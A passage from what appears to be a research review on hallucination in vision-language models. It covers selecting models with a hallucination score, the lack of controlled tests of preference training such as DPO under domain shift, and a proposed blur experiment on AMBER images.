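On new images from two collections where 80% of the questions were misleading, the model chosen by this score had an average error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model chosen by ordinary error. On COCO photographs, the two models had about the same error, at 6.4% and 6.6%, although the team had predicted an improvement. The method also needs 650 to 1,200 labeled items from the target collection to calibrate the detector that estimates $d_j$.

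On the test sets with mostly misleading questions, the model with the lowest POPE error was 3 to 21 points worse than the best model, depending on the collection. But the model with the fewest false "yes" answers to POPE's hardest questions did as well as the full method's choice on the two collections where the method succeeded, though it did worse on many other test sets. So a hallucination score can predict performance on new images when it counts the kind of error that matters there.

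The study compares 40 open models that differ in size, data and design, so its correlations can't isolate the effect of alignment. Mohammad and Younis did not measure one model's reliance on the scene before and after DPO. Doing so would show whether preference training reduces that reliance or just makes the model less likely to answer "yes".

### Where controlled tests are missing

Only studies that test the same model with and without a given kind of training can show its effect.

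| Study | Same model with and without the training | Training examples | Change at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | No | – | Damaged images |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 5,446 pairs | Gaussian noise, as in training |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | 2,100 or 6,400 problems | New tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | About 47,000 to 49,000 questions | Misleading text |
| Xu | Yes | 50,000 to 120,000 pairs | No clean and altered versions |
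| Mohammad and Younis | No | – | New image collections and misleading cues |

There seems to be no controlled test of whether a few thousand preference pairs help or harm a model on images from a new domain. For damaged images, P2-DPO covers only one base model and one kind of noise. RLHF-V and OPA-DPO lowered hallucination on ordinary photographs, but it is unknown whether they would keep that advantage on images with light glass blur.

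A team could fill part of this gap without new labels by blurring or resizing AMBER's photographs and running both the starting checkpoint and the aligned model on them. AMBER's lists of objects still apply as long as the objects remain visible. The team should report false mentions and coverage for both the clean and the altered images.
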